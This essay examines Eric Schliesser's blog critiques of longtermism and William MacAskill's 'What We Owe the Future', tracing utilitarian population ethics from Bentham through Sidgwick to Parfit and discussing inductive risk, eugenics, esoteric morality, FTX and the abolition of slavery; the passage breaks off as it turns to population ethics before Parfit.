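# Eric Schliesser on Longtermism, Parfit and the History of Utilitarianism

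## Schliesser's posts and the line from Bentham to Parfit

Eric Schliesser, a historian of philosophy and political theorist, criticised longtermism in a series of blog posts that began in November 2022. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time; the strong form makes it the top priority. Most of the posts deal with *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argues for longtermism and hopes to build a movement around it. Schliesser treats the book as a recent work in utilitarianism, a tradition more than two centuries old which holds that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most happiness or well-being. He thinks utilitarians seldom ask whether their theory contributed to the disasters in the tradition's past.

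Schliesser published the first post, *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism* (2022), on 13 November, after the failure of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried was a benefactor of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The same month, on his blog Digressions&Impressions, Schliesser wrote about the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Several people then told him he should read MacAskill's book. He did, and wrote a series about it on the group blog Crooked Timber: *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) on 24 November, *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) on 26 November, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) on 5 December, and the fourth part, *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all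 that* (2023), on 13 January.

The series also has a fifth part. Schliesser paused the series in mid-January because most of his remaining objections concerned either genuine uncertainty or disputes in meta-ethics that specialists already knew. He resumed it on 3 March with *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), which is about why longtermists provoke such hostility and why they keep replying that their critics have misunderstood them. On 5 April 2024, he wrote *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) after Bankman-Fried's sentencing set off a new round of attacks on effective altruism. None of these posts is mainly about Sidgwick, who matters a good deal below.

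Schliesser reads MacAskill as a historian would. When MacAskill holds up the Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay as a model, Schliesser asks where Lay learned to behave as he did and traces the behavior to the ancient Cynics, by way of Thomas Stanley's history of philosophy. He says some of his own papers are on "long dead figures". He also tries to keep up with the philosophy of economics, which is why he read the growth models that MacAskill cites. His other posts for Crooked Timber from those months cover Hume, central banks and Dutch academic freedom.

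Schliesser objects to longtermism, not to effective altruism as a whole. At the end of the FTX post he calls himself "a fan of effective altruism, albeit a critic of long-termism", and the first two parts of the series begin by setting aside all the good the movement has done outside longtermism ("mostly wonderful stuff"). He also describes MacAskill as an engaging writer who asks very interesting social questions and draws his examples from all over history, and he grants that a book meant to build a movement should not have to meet the standards of a journal article.

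### What longtermism claims

MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that "positively influencing the longterm future is a ...". Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, finds this wording deceptively modest. Almost everyone thinks we should do something about climate change or nuclear war, but he argues that longtermism is radical because of how far ahead longtermists look when they speak of the long term.

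The argument rests on three premises: future people count morally, there could be very many of them, and we can make their lives go better. Plant (2023) treats these premises as the book's framework in his review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. The first is a moral claim, and the other two are claims about the world. None of them is specifically utilitarian, and someone who believes in rights or in duties of stewardship could accept all three.

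But they are not enough to decide what to put first. To do that, a longtermist needs a way to weigh a benefit to people in the year 5000 against a benefit to people now. The usual way combines impartial aggregation and expected value. Impartial aggregation means adding up everyone's gains and losses with equal weight, wherever and whenever they live. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

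Suppose one project will certainly save 1,000 people alive today. A second has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe in which 100 billion future lives would be lost. Its expected value is 100 billion divided by a million, or 100,000 lives, so by this measure it is a hundred times better than the first. But if the chance is one in a billion, its expected value drops to 100 lives, and the first project is ten times better. Which project is better can therefore depend on a probability that nobody can measure.

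Impartial aggregation also changes what a moral theory is about. A commenter on the FTX post signing as Fergus, who had taken a graduate class with MacAskill, recalled him endorsing a "container view" of morality. On that view, we should assess the whole cosmos, with all the people, pleasure and pain in it, rather than a particular society with its existing relationships. This is one student's recollection, but it fits the book and helps show how far the theory had moved from its beginnings.

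### From Bentham to MacAskill

Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer who gave utilitarianism its classic form in the late eighteenth century, wanted laws and institutions to produce the greatest happiness. He often described happiness as a sum of pleasures. In a comment on Schliesser's first post, a reader called Matt pointed out that other passages in Bentham suggest an average, and guessed that neither Bentham nor John Stuart Mill had worked the matter out. The difference hardly mattered for their purposes. Total happiness is the number of people multiplied by their average happiness, so if a reform of prisons or poor relief leaves the number of people unchanged, it raises the total whenever it raises the average.

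The question of whether to maximize total or average happiness becomes pressing only when a choice affects how many people there will be. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that population ought to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, even if the average would have been higher with fewer people. Philosophers now call the idea behind this the total view, which holds that one population is better than another if its sum of well-being is larger, whatever the average.

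Suppose one world has 10 billion people, each at a welfare level of 80, and another has 20 billion, each at 50. Total welfare is 800 billion in the first and 1,000 billion in the second. The second world is therefore better on the total view, though worse on an average view, even though everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the first. The smaller world would be better on the total view only if welfare in the larger one fell below 40 per person.

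On a planet with finite resources, Sidgwick's rule implies a limit to population growth. The population should grow as long as an extra 1 per cent of people lowers average happiness by less than 1 per cent, because the total is still rising. Once the average falls faster than that, growth should stop. If average welfare fell in a straight line between the two worlds just described, the best population would be about 18.3 billion, at a level of 55, with a total of roughly 1,008 billion. A population of 20 billion would therefore be slightly too large.

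Without that limit, a population of 1.1 trillion, each at a level of 1, beats both of the worlds above, with a total of 1,100 billion. Parfit made this result famous in *Reasons and Persons* as the repugnant conclusion. *The Problem with Longtermism* (Hyde, 2023) summarizes it as the claim that for any world of equal and immensely happy people, there is a better one in which people have lives barely worth living, provided there are enough of them. As the name shows, Parfit considered this a problem for a theory of population to solve, not a goal.

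Sidgwick clearly influenced Parfit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* lists Parfit and Peter Singer among the many who acknowledged the *Methods* as a vital source. Parfit's influence on MacAskill is just as clear, because MacAskill states it himself. In a passage that Schliesser quotes at the start of his fourth part, MacAskill calls the publication of *Reasons and Persons* the "watershed moment" for population ethics, the study of how to judge actions that change who will exist, how many people will exist, and how well they live. He adds that, of the areas of philosophy Parfit opened up, none has shaped his worldview more.

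Two other Oxford philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, belong in this last stretch. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. Alice Crary recounts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that Ord and MacAskill began to use "longtermism" for a view common among effective altruists at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* describes Bostrom as using many of the same conceptual tools that Ord and MacAskill used for effective altruism, above all utilitarianism. Both accounts are hostile. Shared tools are also weaker evidence than shared conclusions, since a philosopher can work out what utilitarianism implies without believing it.

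Schliesser's clearest statement of this line is a comment he left under his first post, in reply to a reader who could not see where "all sorts of crazy stuff" about the long term had come from. He answered that longtermism has foundations in professional philosophy, "some of it very good and prestigious", and named Parfit and Bostrom. In the post he speaks of Bentham and Mill, and in the second part of the series he calls Parfit MacAskill's "much more socially cautious hero". The FTX post does not name Sidgwick, though Schliesser comes close when he brings up esoteric morality, the idea that it may be right to act on a moral theory in secret while teaching the public something else, which readers of Sidgwick's *Methods* know well. The line from Bentham through Sidgwick to Parfit is therefore a reconstruction, though a fairly safe one.

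### Did Sidgwick break with Bentham and Mill?

The reader who complained of crazy stuff was John Quiggin, an Australian economist who also writes for Crooked Timber. He has since developed his own account of where utilitarianism went wrong, which differs from Schliesser's and bears on whether longtermism descends from Bentham.

In John Q (2026), *Utilitarianism: it all went wrong with Sidgwick*, Quiggin argues that the early utilitarians, from Bentham to Mill, cared about the people already in a community and the children who would actually join it, and gave no weight to hypothetical extra people. He uses this to explain why they wanted smaller families, which would be puzzling if they had wanted the largest possible sum of happiness. They accepted the economist Thomas Malthus's claim that unchecked population growth would push most people down to subsistence, and one of them, Francis Place,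 took serious legal risks in the 1820s to spread information about contraception. On Quiggin's account, Sidgwick replaced their position with the total view and, in the same few pages, turned a philosophy of public policy into a code for individual conduct, with an air of authority and very little argument. Quiggin also charged that Sidgwick judged acts by their actual rather than their expected results, but he withdrew the quotation behind this charge when he could no longer find it in the book.

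Support for birth control, as in Place's pamphlets, is weak evidence for an average view because it also fits the total view. The political philosopher Chris Bertram had given the reason years earlier, in a reply to Quiggin under Schliesser's first post. If the starving have lives that are worse than no life at all, each additional starving person lowers the total as well as the average, so a believer in the total view will also want smaller families.

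Sidgwick's wording gives Quiggin more support. Sidgwick contrasts his rule with the assumption that the aim is the highest average, which he says "political economists of the school of Malthus" often seem to make. So he thought he was correcting somebody. But he describes an assumption rather than a worked-out position, and he attributes it to economists, not to Bentham or Mill.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, a defender of utilitarianism, replied to Quiggin in "Sidgwick Defended", on his blog Good Thoughts. He agrees that Sidgwick was influential, especially through Parfit, but denies that Sidgwick turned against an earlier utilitarian position. He argues that Bentham and Mill had never considered whether possible people count, and that it is anachronistic to read their silence as a decision to leave them out. He asks whether either of them would have approved of voluntary human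 extinction if it let the last generation consume a little more. That is hard to imagine, particularly of Mill, who wrote of "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being". Chappell adds that Quiggin has misdescribed longtermism, which does not depend on the total view.

The texts contradict Quiggin on individual conduct. Chappell cites Mill's sentence that "actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". In the comments on Schliesser's fourth part, Matt had already quoted an even plainer sentence from Bentham, which says that the principle of utility covers "every action of a private individual" as well as every measure of government. Quiggin can fairly say that Bentham spent his life on policy, but that emphasis did not limit the theory.

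The disagreement behind this history, about whether the total view is a mistake, continues. Quiggin set out his alternative in John Q (2023), *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*. He argues that a couple deciding whether to have a child should compare the two situations. If they have the child, it counts equally with everyone else in the family, but if they don't, it makes no sense to add a weight for someone who never exists. They should not have the child if the family would be better off without it. Quiggin concludes that we should maximise average well-being.

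An average view does not exclude hypothetical people, as Chappell notes. If everyone now alive has a welfare level of 80, creating one more person at 90 raises the average, which is an improvement on this view even though nobody who already existed has gained anything. The view also has odd results. In an example Matt quoted from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, adding a single hermit on a distant planet to a universe of extremely happy people makes things worse, because the hermit's life, though very good, is slightly below the average. Quiggin replied that utilitarianism is a political philosophy and that what happens on a planet we never communicate with cannot matter to us.

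That reply depends on restricting the theory's scope, which Bertram rejected. Commenting on Quiggin's 2026 post, he objected that almost any policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so no clear line separates the children who will actually exist from merely hypothetical ones. He argued that one cannot rescue utilitarianism by ruling its absurd conclusions out of scope. In his opinion, Sidgwick and Parfit had the courage to follow the argument, and the conclusions they reached are a reason to give up the theory. Quiggin thinks the repugnant conclusion is more like an impossibility theorem, a sign that no ethical theory can be both rigorous and unrestricted in scope, and that the sensible response is to return to the more limited project of Bentham and Mill.

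Chappell has the stronger historical argument, at least on the evidence the two sides present. Bentham and Mill left a gap, which Sidgwick filled in a way they might or might not have accepted. Schliesser can accept this, because his complaint is that utilitarians do not look back at the effects their theory has had in practice. That complaint would stand even if all of them had preferred average to total utility.

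## The evidence from history: eugenics, FTX and the abolition of slavery

Utilitarians are not the only philosophers who forget their past. Schliesser opens the FTX post with Hobbes, Descartes, Bentham, Frege and Carnap as examples of thinkers who set the old books aside and started again, often with beautiful results. He finds it odd that utilitarians still work this way after two centuries, and explains it by the way they reason. A utilitarian asks what to do next and takes the present state of the world as the baseline, so studying the tradition's history takes time away from doing good. Studying it may even look like the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of letting unrecoverable costs influence a decision about the future.

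Forgetting also helps with recruitment, because an earnest newcomer can learn a few clear principles and start applying them almost at once. Newcomers also take existing institutions as given, so they tend to think they can do more good by working inside them, "say by making lots of money trading in crypto-currency", than by fighting entrenched injustice through politics. Schliesser names exceptions to this forgetting, among them the historian Bart Schultz, but he thinks nobody has matched Élie Halévy's history of the early utilitarians, which is about a century old.

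Schliesser argues that when things go wrong, utilitarians blame misguided practitioners, false beliefs or the wrong sort of utilitarianism. In his view, they never ask whether utilitarian thinking itself causes the trouble when people put it into practice. So they leave the risk of using their theory out of the consequences they weigh.

The first step is weaker than the rest. Avoiding the sunk-cost fallacy requires ignoring past costs, but not past evidence, and a utilitarian choosing between two policies should want to know how similar policies turned out. So forgetting the past is a habit that utilitarianism does not require. Schliesser's evidence for the habit is his own reading of the literature, and he admits he may have missed someone.

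### Inductive risk

Schliesser calls the missing item inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting and acting on a claim or theory that turns out to be wrong. The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where Heather Douglas revived it. A toxicologist judging whether a chemical is safe can err in either direction, but if people are going to drink it, wrongly calling it safe is by far the worse error, so she should ask for more evidence before doing so. In *Adam Smith as Systematic Philosopher and Public Thinker*, Schliesser told Rhodes that Smith held a general version of this idea, that we should judge a theory by the consequences of taking it as true as well as by whether it is true.

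Suppose officials calculate that a programme will raise welfare by 100 units, but one in ten programmes justified by this kind of reasoning rests on a serious mistake and lowers welfare by 2,000. The expected value is then 0.9 × 100 minus 0.1 × 2,000, or −110. The officials will go ahead unless they include the chance of such a mistake in their calculation.

Schliesser calls the omission peculiar because the sum uses only utilitarian considerations. Tracking inductive risk, he writes, "just is tracking consequences". He wants utilitarians to make this accounting part of their ordinary practice instead of leaving it to critics. The one in ten is difficult to estimate, however. Even a rough figure would have to come from the record of earlier programmes, which he says utilitarians neglect.

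### Eugenics and the other cases

His cases are coercive negative eugenics, in which governments forcibly stopped people they judged unfit from having children; imperialism, which Bentham rejected but Mill and others supported because they believed their civilisation was superior; and "bread and butter social debacles" that followed from once-popular economics or well-meaning policy. He gives no example of the last kind, and he doesn't trace how utilitarian reasoning led to the harm in any of the three. (He returns to eugenics, and to Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, when he writes about population ethics.) The list shows that utilitarians were involved, but not that utilitarianism was the cause.

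A commenter signing as MisterMr asked how Schliesser knew that these were disasters. MisterMr presumed that he had estimated that they greatly reduced general happiness, and concluded, "Hence, utilitarianism wins again!" But someone can condemn forced sterilisation because it violates a person's rights, without estimating its effect on happiness. And if MisterMr is right, utilitarians have even more reason to do what Schliesser asks, since the losses were enormous by their own measure.

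Another commenter, Sashas, objected that every philosophical tradition has similar wrongs in its past. Schliesser partly agrees, since he ends the post by saying that professional philosophers in general assume their hands are clean. He also claims that utilitarians examine their past less than Kantians, Humeans or virtue ethicists do, but he bases this on an impression, not a systematic comparison. Utilitarians do have a special reason to examine it, because their theory judges the teaching of utilitarianism, like any other act, by its consequences, whereas a Kantian can say that the effects of teaching Kant have no bearing on what is right.

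The best start Schliesser knows of within philosophy is Allen Buchanan's 2007 paper *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, which uses coercive eugenics to challenge the way many philosophers conceive of ethics. Pat D, a reader who discussed the paper on a University at Buffalo blog in 2020, took Buchanan to be arguing that people considered individual rights but discounted them for bogus reasons supplied by bogus experts, rather than simply ignoring them for the sake of the general good. Many eugenicists assumed, for example, that people inherited poverty, vagrancy and prostitution as genetic traits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

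Buchanan concludes that ethics must include "social moral epistemology", which compares how well different institutions produce, transmit and sustain the beliefs that moral judgment depends on. Two years later, in *Philosophy and public policy*, Buchanan (2009) described "meta-virtues" that would protect people against the more predictable ways morality goes wrong, including those that their own institutions encourage.

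This helps Schliesser less than he suggests. "The circulation of false beliefs" is one of the excuses he accuses utilitarians of making, and Buchanan holds that false beliefs were a large part of what went wrong. Unlike those utilitarians, though, Buchanan thinks ethics should ask why so many people trusted the wrong experts. Schliesser himself says that this is not the whole of the inductive risk, presumably because honest experts with true beliefs could still apply a bad theory. The remedy, closer attention to institutions, is also untested. Stephen Kershnar, another of the Buffalo readers, found no argument in the paper that it would have improved the debate over eugenics, and he pointed out that whoever vets dangerous research may be biased too.

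Schliesser complains that hardly anyone took up *Institutions, beliefs and ethics* (2007). The University of Arizona's entry for the paper lists 25 citations in Scopus, which is consistent with his complaint, though people may have considered the argument without citing it. He says the most serious response he found amounted to "this time is different", because the new "liberal" eugenics would not involve coercion. *A not so new eugenics* describes a group of writers, including Nick Bostrom, who take this line and expect liberal eugenics to be pluralistic, to rest on good science and to respect individual rights. The lack of coercion is a real difference, but the appeal to good science is less reassuring, since the older eugenicists also trusted their experts.

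### Esoteric morality

Utilitarians have long debated how far they may deceive the public about morality, and this debate seems to Schliesser to be "crying out for" an analysis of inductive risk. Cholbi (2021), in *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, calls a moral theory esoteric if it is true but, by its own standards, some people ought not to believe it or use it to decide what to do.

Sidgwick argued for this on the grounds that if the aim of morality is to bring about the best outcome, we should judge people's moral beliefs by their results, just as we judge their acts. If some people would do more good by believing in the ordinary rules against lying and killing, he thought, they ought to believe in those rules rather than in utilitarianism. He even held that utilitarians should keep this doctrine itself fairly quiet. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended esoteric morality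 in 2010, arguing that whether to keep a moral justification secret is itself a moral question, so critics cannot rule out secrecy by definition. Bernard Williams called the idea elitist, and Parfit remarked that "deception about morality may seem especially wrong".

Fergus, the former student of MacAskill's, saw nothing to worry about. He wrote under the FTX post that nobody can calculate all the consequences of every choice, so of course utilitarians use rules of thumb. Matt replied that esoteric morality is a different idea, in which an elite knows the true morality and acts on it, lying where that does good, while everyone else gets "a sort of Sunday-school morality". Cholbi makes the same distinction, saying that followers of an indirect theory may use shortcuts but are all free to know what the shortcuts are for. Fergus agreed that Sidgwick had held the elitist version but doubted that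 anybody particularly defends it now. However, de Lazari-Radek and Singer had subtitled their paper "A Defence of Esoteric Morality".

Schliesser does not explain why the debate needs a risk analysis, but Cholbi's paper suggests a reason. Cholbi observes that insiders, the believers in an esoteric theory, have strong motives to hide evidence for it from outsiders. People who do not know which theory guides decisions about them cannot easily object that it has gone wrong, so an error in an esoteric theory could go uncorrected for longer than the same error in a public one.

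But suppose utilitarians did the analysis and found that believing in utilitarianism tends to make people dangerous. By Sidgwick's reasoning, they should stop teaching the theory, though they would not have to conclude that it was false. So inductive risk cannot refute utilitarianism, but it can count heavily against spreading it or building a movement on it.

A movement can't use this defence as easily. Sebo (2023) points out in *Esoteric Altruism* that effective altruism is a practical project, and that while a moral theory can plausibly be correct even if nobody should accept it, it is hard to see how a project could be. He guesses that effective altruism is partly esoteric, in that its members often do better by aiming at more immediate goals than "the most good possible" and may in some cases have to deceive others or themselves. He thinks this is true of many projects and not a serious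 problem, but he leaves open whether effective altruism is esoteric in some worse sense.

### FTX

Schliesser's claim about FTX is narrower than the title of his post suggests. "I am not implicating utilitarianism in the apparent ponzi scheme," he writes, and he allows in a footnote that it may have been simple theft. (A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with the money of later ones.) He criticizes the Twitter thread in which MacAskill responded to the collapse. In Schliesser's view, by treating the problem as Bankman-Fried's lack of integrity and not looking at "the underlying tool", MacAskill would "undoubtedly manage to learn no serious lesson at all".

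Schliesser has three complaints about the thread. MacAskill did not mention that he had encouraged Bankman-Fried, over lunch, to "earn to give", meaning to make as much money as possible and donate it. He did not discuss the warning signs, although in April 2022 Bankman-Fried had described his business in terms that commentators compared to a Ponzi scheme. And he wrote that worries about people misusing effective altruist ideas had once seemed to him "speculative and unlikely", as though such misuse had never happened before.

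Schliesser stops quoting too early. MacAskill went straight on to say that he had probably been wrong, and that both he and the community would have to reflect on what should change. In the same thread, he pointed readers to earlier warnings from inside the movement against letting the ends justify the means, including an essay by Holden Karnofsky on the perils of maximisation. So some effective altruists had considered that the tool might be dangerous, but they had not learned this from what earlier utilitarians did with it, as Schliesser wanted them to.

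Several readers thought that philosophy had nothing to do with the FTX fraud. Fergus wrote that there are plenty of crypto frauds and that this one needed no special explanation, since money had corrupted a man who had a great deal of it around him. Trader Joe called it theft, "as old as the stones", and thought a little regulation would have stopped it. They may well be right about the crime, and Schliesser has not said otherwise, but this does not explain why people who pride themselves on weighing evidence trusted Bankman-Fried for so long. Fergus later read some accounts that made him more inclined to connect the fraud with Bankman-Fried's moral views, but he added that other effective altruists close to Bankman-Fried seemed to have recognised his approach and rejected it.

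Quiggin warned against hindsight. He wrote that it had not been obvious until a week or so earlier that FTX was a fraud, and that the financial system, the press and politicians had all treated crypto as a source of genuine assets. In *Private Epistemic Virtue, Public Vices* (2015), Schliesser and Merel Lefevere had already called defences of this kind "The-Everybody-Did-It" syndrome and treated them as a symptom of collective negligence. Their example is the Dutch government's economic forecasting agency, which failed to consider how a collapse like Lehman Brothers' in 2008 might affect the economy, and later noted that all the other forecasters had failed too. Lefevere and Schliesser argue that a scientific community can be morally responsible for consequences that none of its members foresaw, if it has made itself closed-minded or overconfident. They recommend "active pluralism", deliberately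 making room for competing approaches before giving policy advice.

The chapter is about policy scientists, and effective altruists are not quite that, but it explains why the word "integrity" annoyed Schliesser so much, because he was asking about the character of a community rather than of one man. But if every shared failure counted as negligence, nobody could ever be innocently surprised. To show negligence, he needs signs that people could have noticed in time, and his best one is that April interview.

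MacAskill later returned to the subject in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), which gathers updates and lessons from two podcast interviews. He says that he had a blog post ready by March 2023, but that his lawyers had advised him against speaking, and that the firm investigating the matter for Effective Ventures, an effective altruist charity, then strongly opposed publication because it might influence witnesses. He still feels "pretty clueless", he says, about what the right decisions would have been. One of the interviews, on Clearer Thinking (2024), addressed whether Bankman-Fried was "naive in his application of utilitarianism". That question at least concerns the theory, but its wording already places the fault in how he applied it, which is where Schliesser says utilitarians always place it.

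In a comment on *Personal reflections on FTX*, one reader argued that consequentialist reasoning had helped motivate the fraud. He wrote that effective altruists make up about a millionth of the world's population, yet had committed more than a tenth of the largest financial frauds ever. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single case makes up a tenth of a list of ten frauds, and we can't learn much about a group's tendencies from one case, however large.

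### Who ended slavery?

Thirteen days after the FTX post, Schliesser turned to the abolition of slavery, an example MacAskill uses himself. In his chapter on moral change, MacAskill credits abolition in part to a fairly small group of Quakers, especially Benjamin Lay. He keeps a print of Lay next to his monitor and writes that "we should aspire to be weirdos like him." He calls Lay a moral entrepreneur, his term for someone who changes a society's morality by thinking and campaigning against its norms.

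Schliesser objects that slavery also ended through revolution, war and "the buying off of slaveowners". The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue freed themselves by force, and the colony became independent as Haiti in 1804. A civil war ended slavery in the United States. In the 1830s the British Parliament paid slaveowners £20 million in compensation. MacAskill discusses the Haitian revolution mostly in his endnotes, without explaining what it was, and Schliesser does not recall seeing the Civil War mentioned. MacAskill does not mention Toussaint Louverture, John Brown or Lincoln.

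But MacAskill was asking a narrower question, in a passage that Schliesser quotes at the start of his post. MacAskill says a full account of abolition would need its own book and would cover the resistance of enslaved people and the work of Frederick Douglass, Sojourner Truth and Harriet Tubman. He wants to know whether abolition was contingent, meaning that it might easily not have happened, so he looks at the parts of the history that are hard to explain. Following the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, he is surprised that people who benefited from slavery attacked it, and that they succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s when no such campaign had succeeded in any earlier slave society. He finds the resistance of slaves themselves easy to understand.

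That answers the charge that MacAskill simply left things out. But Schliesser's examples are still relevant to the narrower question. To argue that abolition depended on the Quakers, MacAskill has to show that slavery would probably have survived without them, which means considering every other way it might have ended, including the unsurprising ones. He can fairly choose not to write about slave revolts in the chapter because historians can easily explain them, but he still needs to take them into account when judging whether abolition would have happened anyway.

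Haiti is the best of Schliesser's examples, because the enslaved won there. MacAskill could reply that revolts were common and nearly always failed, so something else must have been different in Haiti. That difference would have to include war and the weakness of the French state, the political causes Schliesser says MacAskill neglects. The compensation of slaveowners is a weaker example, because Parliament had no reason to buy them out until enough people wanted slavery to end. The payments therefore followed from the change of opinion that MacAskill describes, even if that change would not have been enough without them. A commenter, Ebenezer Scrooge, thought Schliesser had convincingly shown that moral entrepreneurship was insufficient, and asked whether it was ever necessary. Schliesser does not say, though he grants that the world needs moral entrepreneurs.

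He also thinks MacAskill starts the story too late. Lay greatly admired Thomas Tryon, an earlier critic of slavery. Some of the early Stoics were arguably against it, many cultures did without it, and MacAskill relegates Catholic opposition to an endnote. MacAskill also leaves out later non-Quaker thinkers such as James Beattie, Joseph Priestley and Adam Smith. This evidence partly supports MacAskill. If people had condemned slavery for centuries while it continued, then effective campaigns against it were rare, which is roughly his point. But it also means that having the right moral idea was never enough, and we would need to know which institutions finally allowed the idea to win. Schliesser says MacAskill has "remarkably little theoretical interest" in institutions.

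### The authority to legislate for the future

The second post ends by questioning the longtermists' authority. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can still blow into many shapes but which may soon set, a danger he calls value lock-in. He says the result is largely up to us. Schliesser, who calls the longtermists "self-elect", answers that MacAskill does not say who authorised them to become philosophical legislators for later generations. He adds that their noble intentions are irrelevant, since consequentialists judge by results.

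Benjamin Lay and other abolitionists also meant to bind later generations without anyone's authorisation, and few people now wish the abolitionists had asked permission first. Future people cannot consent to anything we do, including writing a constitution or burning coal. If lasting influence required their authority, almost every serious reform would be illegitimate, and so would leaving things as they are.

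Schliesser cannot be against philosophical legislators as such. In the interview with Rhodes he says approvingly that Smith promoted the idea of "intellectual legislators of mankind", and in his work on the history of philosophy he uses the phrase "philosophic prophecy" for the ways the concepts philosophers form can shape possible futures. He admires how Smith went about this. Smith proposed dozens of large reforms, but he took responsibility for the foreseeable effects of his words, did not assume people would be more reasonable than their institutions made them, and avoided what Schliesser calls "government house utilitarianism", the rule of an enlightened few who keep their real principles to themselves.

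A better version of the complaint is therefore about accountability. Lay harangued his fellow Quakers in person, and they could and did disown him. People in the distant future cannot disown longtermists, so institutions that exist now have to hold longtermists to account. MacAskill has part of an answer, because he wants political experiments and fears that a world government might suppress valuable practices. But Schliesser notes that MacAskill explains experimentation mainly as more cultural and intellectual diversity, and that the one political experiment he mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities, without mentioning the massacre at Tiananmen Square. MacAskill also praises military rivalry between states for the technology it produces, two chapters after warning that a war between great powers could end in human extinction.

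## The evidence from the texts: Parfit, population ethics and the claims of the living

*Reasons and Persons* ends with a comparison of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each is worse than the one before, but Parfit guessed that most people would find the gap between peace and the first war larger than the gap between the two wars. He thought the second gap was "very much greater" because, as The New York Review of Books paraphrases him, killing the last 1 per cent would destroy the entire future of humanity.

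Most people are right that the first gap is larger if we count only deaths. Of today's 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill the remaining 80 million as well, so the first gap is 99 times the second. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could have descendants. *What We Owe the Past*, a critical essay in the journal Logos, quotes MacAskill's calculation that 80 trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species and stays about as numerous as it is now. Future people would then outnumber the living by ten thousand to one, and counting them would make the second gap about ten thousand times the first.

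That assumes the survivors recover. If they had only a 40 per cent chance of rebuilding, the first war would eliminate 48 trillion expected future lives, and killing the survivors would eliminate another 32 trillion. The first gap would then be the larger one. A forum post, *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, criticises longtermists for concentrating mostly on near-term extinction when they say they want a vast and happy future, and cites Parfit's comparison as an example.

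Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess, changing his 99 per cent to 80. Of the 213 people in their British control group who ranked the outcomes as he expected, only 23 per cent thought the second gap was larger. The figure was 50 per cent in a group asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77 per cent in a group who read that the survivors' descendants would live in a world better than ours in every conceivable way. So Parfit was right about most people's first answer, and many people share his own view when they think about the future, although the largest shift came from describing a future that nobody can guarantee.

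### Non-Religious Ethics

Parfit gives two reasons for caring so much about the lost future. Classical utilitarians would regret the happiness that nobody will now enjoy. Other people, who see little value in a sum of happiness, would regret the lost achievements in the arts, the sciences and the progress towards a just world. The second reason leads him to the book's last paragraph, which Chappell reproduced on his blog as *Parfit on the Birth of Ethics* (2006). Parfit writes that progress could be greatest in whatever is now least advanced, which he thinks is "Non-Religious Ethics". He counts very few people who made it their life's work before the 1960s, perhaps including Buddha and Confucius, and later Hume and Sidgwick. He writes that belief in God had "prevented the free development of moral reasoning". He concludes that "it is not irrational to have high hopes", because disbelief is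 so recent that we can't yet tell whether everyone will come to agree about ethics, as in mathematics.

Schliesser discussed these pages in November 2022, in the fourth part of his series on MacAskill, where he recalls that Parfit had "soft-Nietzschean reasons" for leaving religious thinkers out of the story. The book's epigraph probably helps to explain the phrase. It comes from a section of *The Gay Science* in which Nietzsche calls the death of God the greatest recent event and says that the sea lies open again to those who seek knowledge. Parfit also treats disbelief as a recent event that frees inquiry. His version would be soft because he hoped that secular philosophers would make progress and perhaps agree, whereas Nietzsche expected European morality to collapse along with the faith that had supported it.

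Schliesser had been wary of Parfit's idea of philosophy for at least a decade. In *On What Matters*, Parfit wrote that if all facts were natural facts, then he, Sidgwick, the moral philosopher W. D. Ross and many others "would have wasted much of our lives". Schliesser took him to mean that failure in philosophy is pure waste. Chappell replied in *Parfit on Philosophical Waste* (January 2012) that Parfit was afraid of having worked on empty questions, like whether the pope is a bachelor. Sidgwick and Ross held conflicting theories, so at least one of them was mistaken, but Parfit did not think that either had wasted his life as a result. Schliesser answered in the comments that even verbal disputes can help other projects or have aesthetic qualities, and he accused Parfit of an "extreme monism on what matters in a philosophic life". Chappell is right about the passage, but Schliesser's answer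 still counts against the word "wasted". Schroeder also resisted it, calling the opening section of *What Matters about Meta-ethics?* "Why Parfit's Life Has Not Been Wasted".

Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, objects more directly to the closing paragraph. The usual story, that moral agreement breaks down as belief in God recedes, is the reverse of Parfit's. Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, but people in the ancient world agreed just as widely that it was justifiable. Rosen thinks the change is a huge moral improvement, but he doubts that there is more agreement than before. He also denies that religious ethics is mainly about obeying commands. On the dominant Christian view, God commands what people can recognise as good by their own reason, which is why Catholic thinkers felt free to take so much from Aristotle. If that is right, there is no good reason for a history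 of moral reasoning to leave out the religious authors, several of whom wrote about population.

### Population ethics before Parfit

MacAskill calls secular discussion of population ethics "strikingly scarce". In his account, the early utilitarians and their critics discussed it briefly, and it then received only sporadic attention until Parfit. In an endnote, he says the Mohists of ancient China don't count because they did not discuss the benefits and drawbacks of a larger population.

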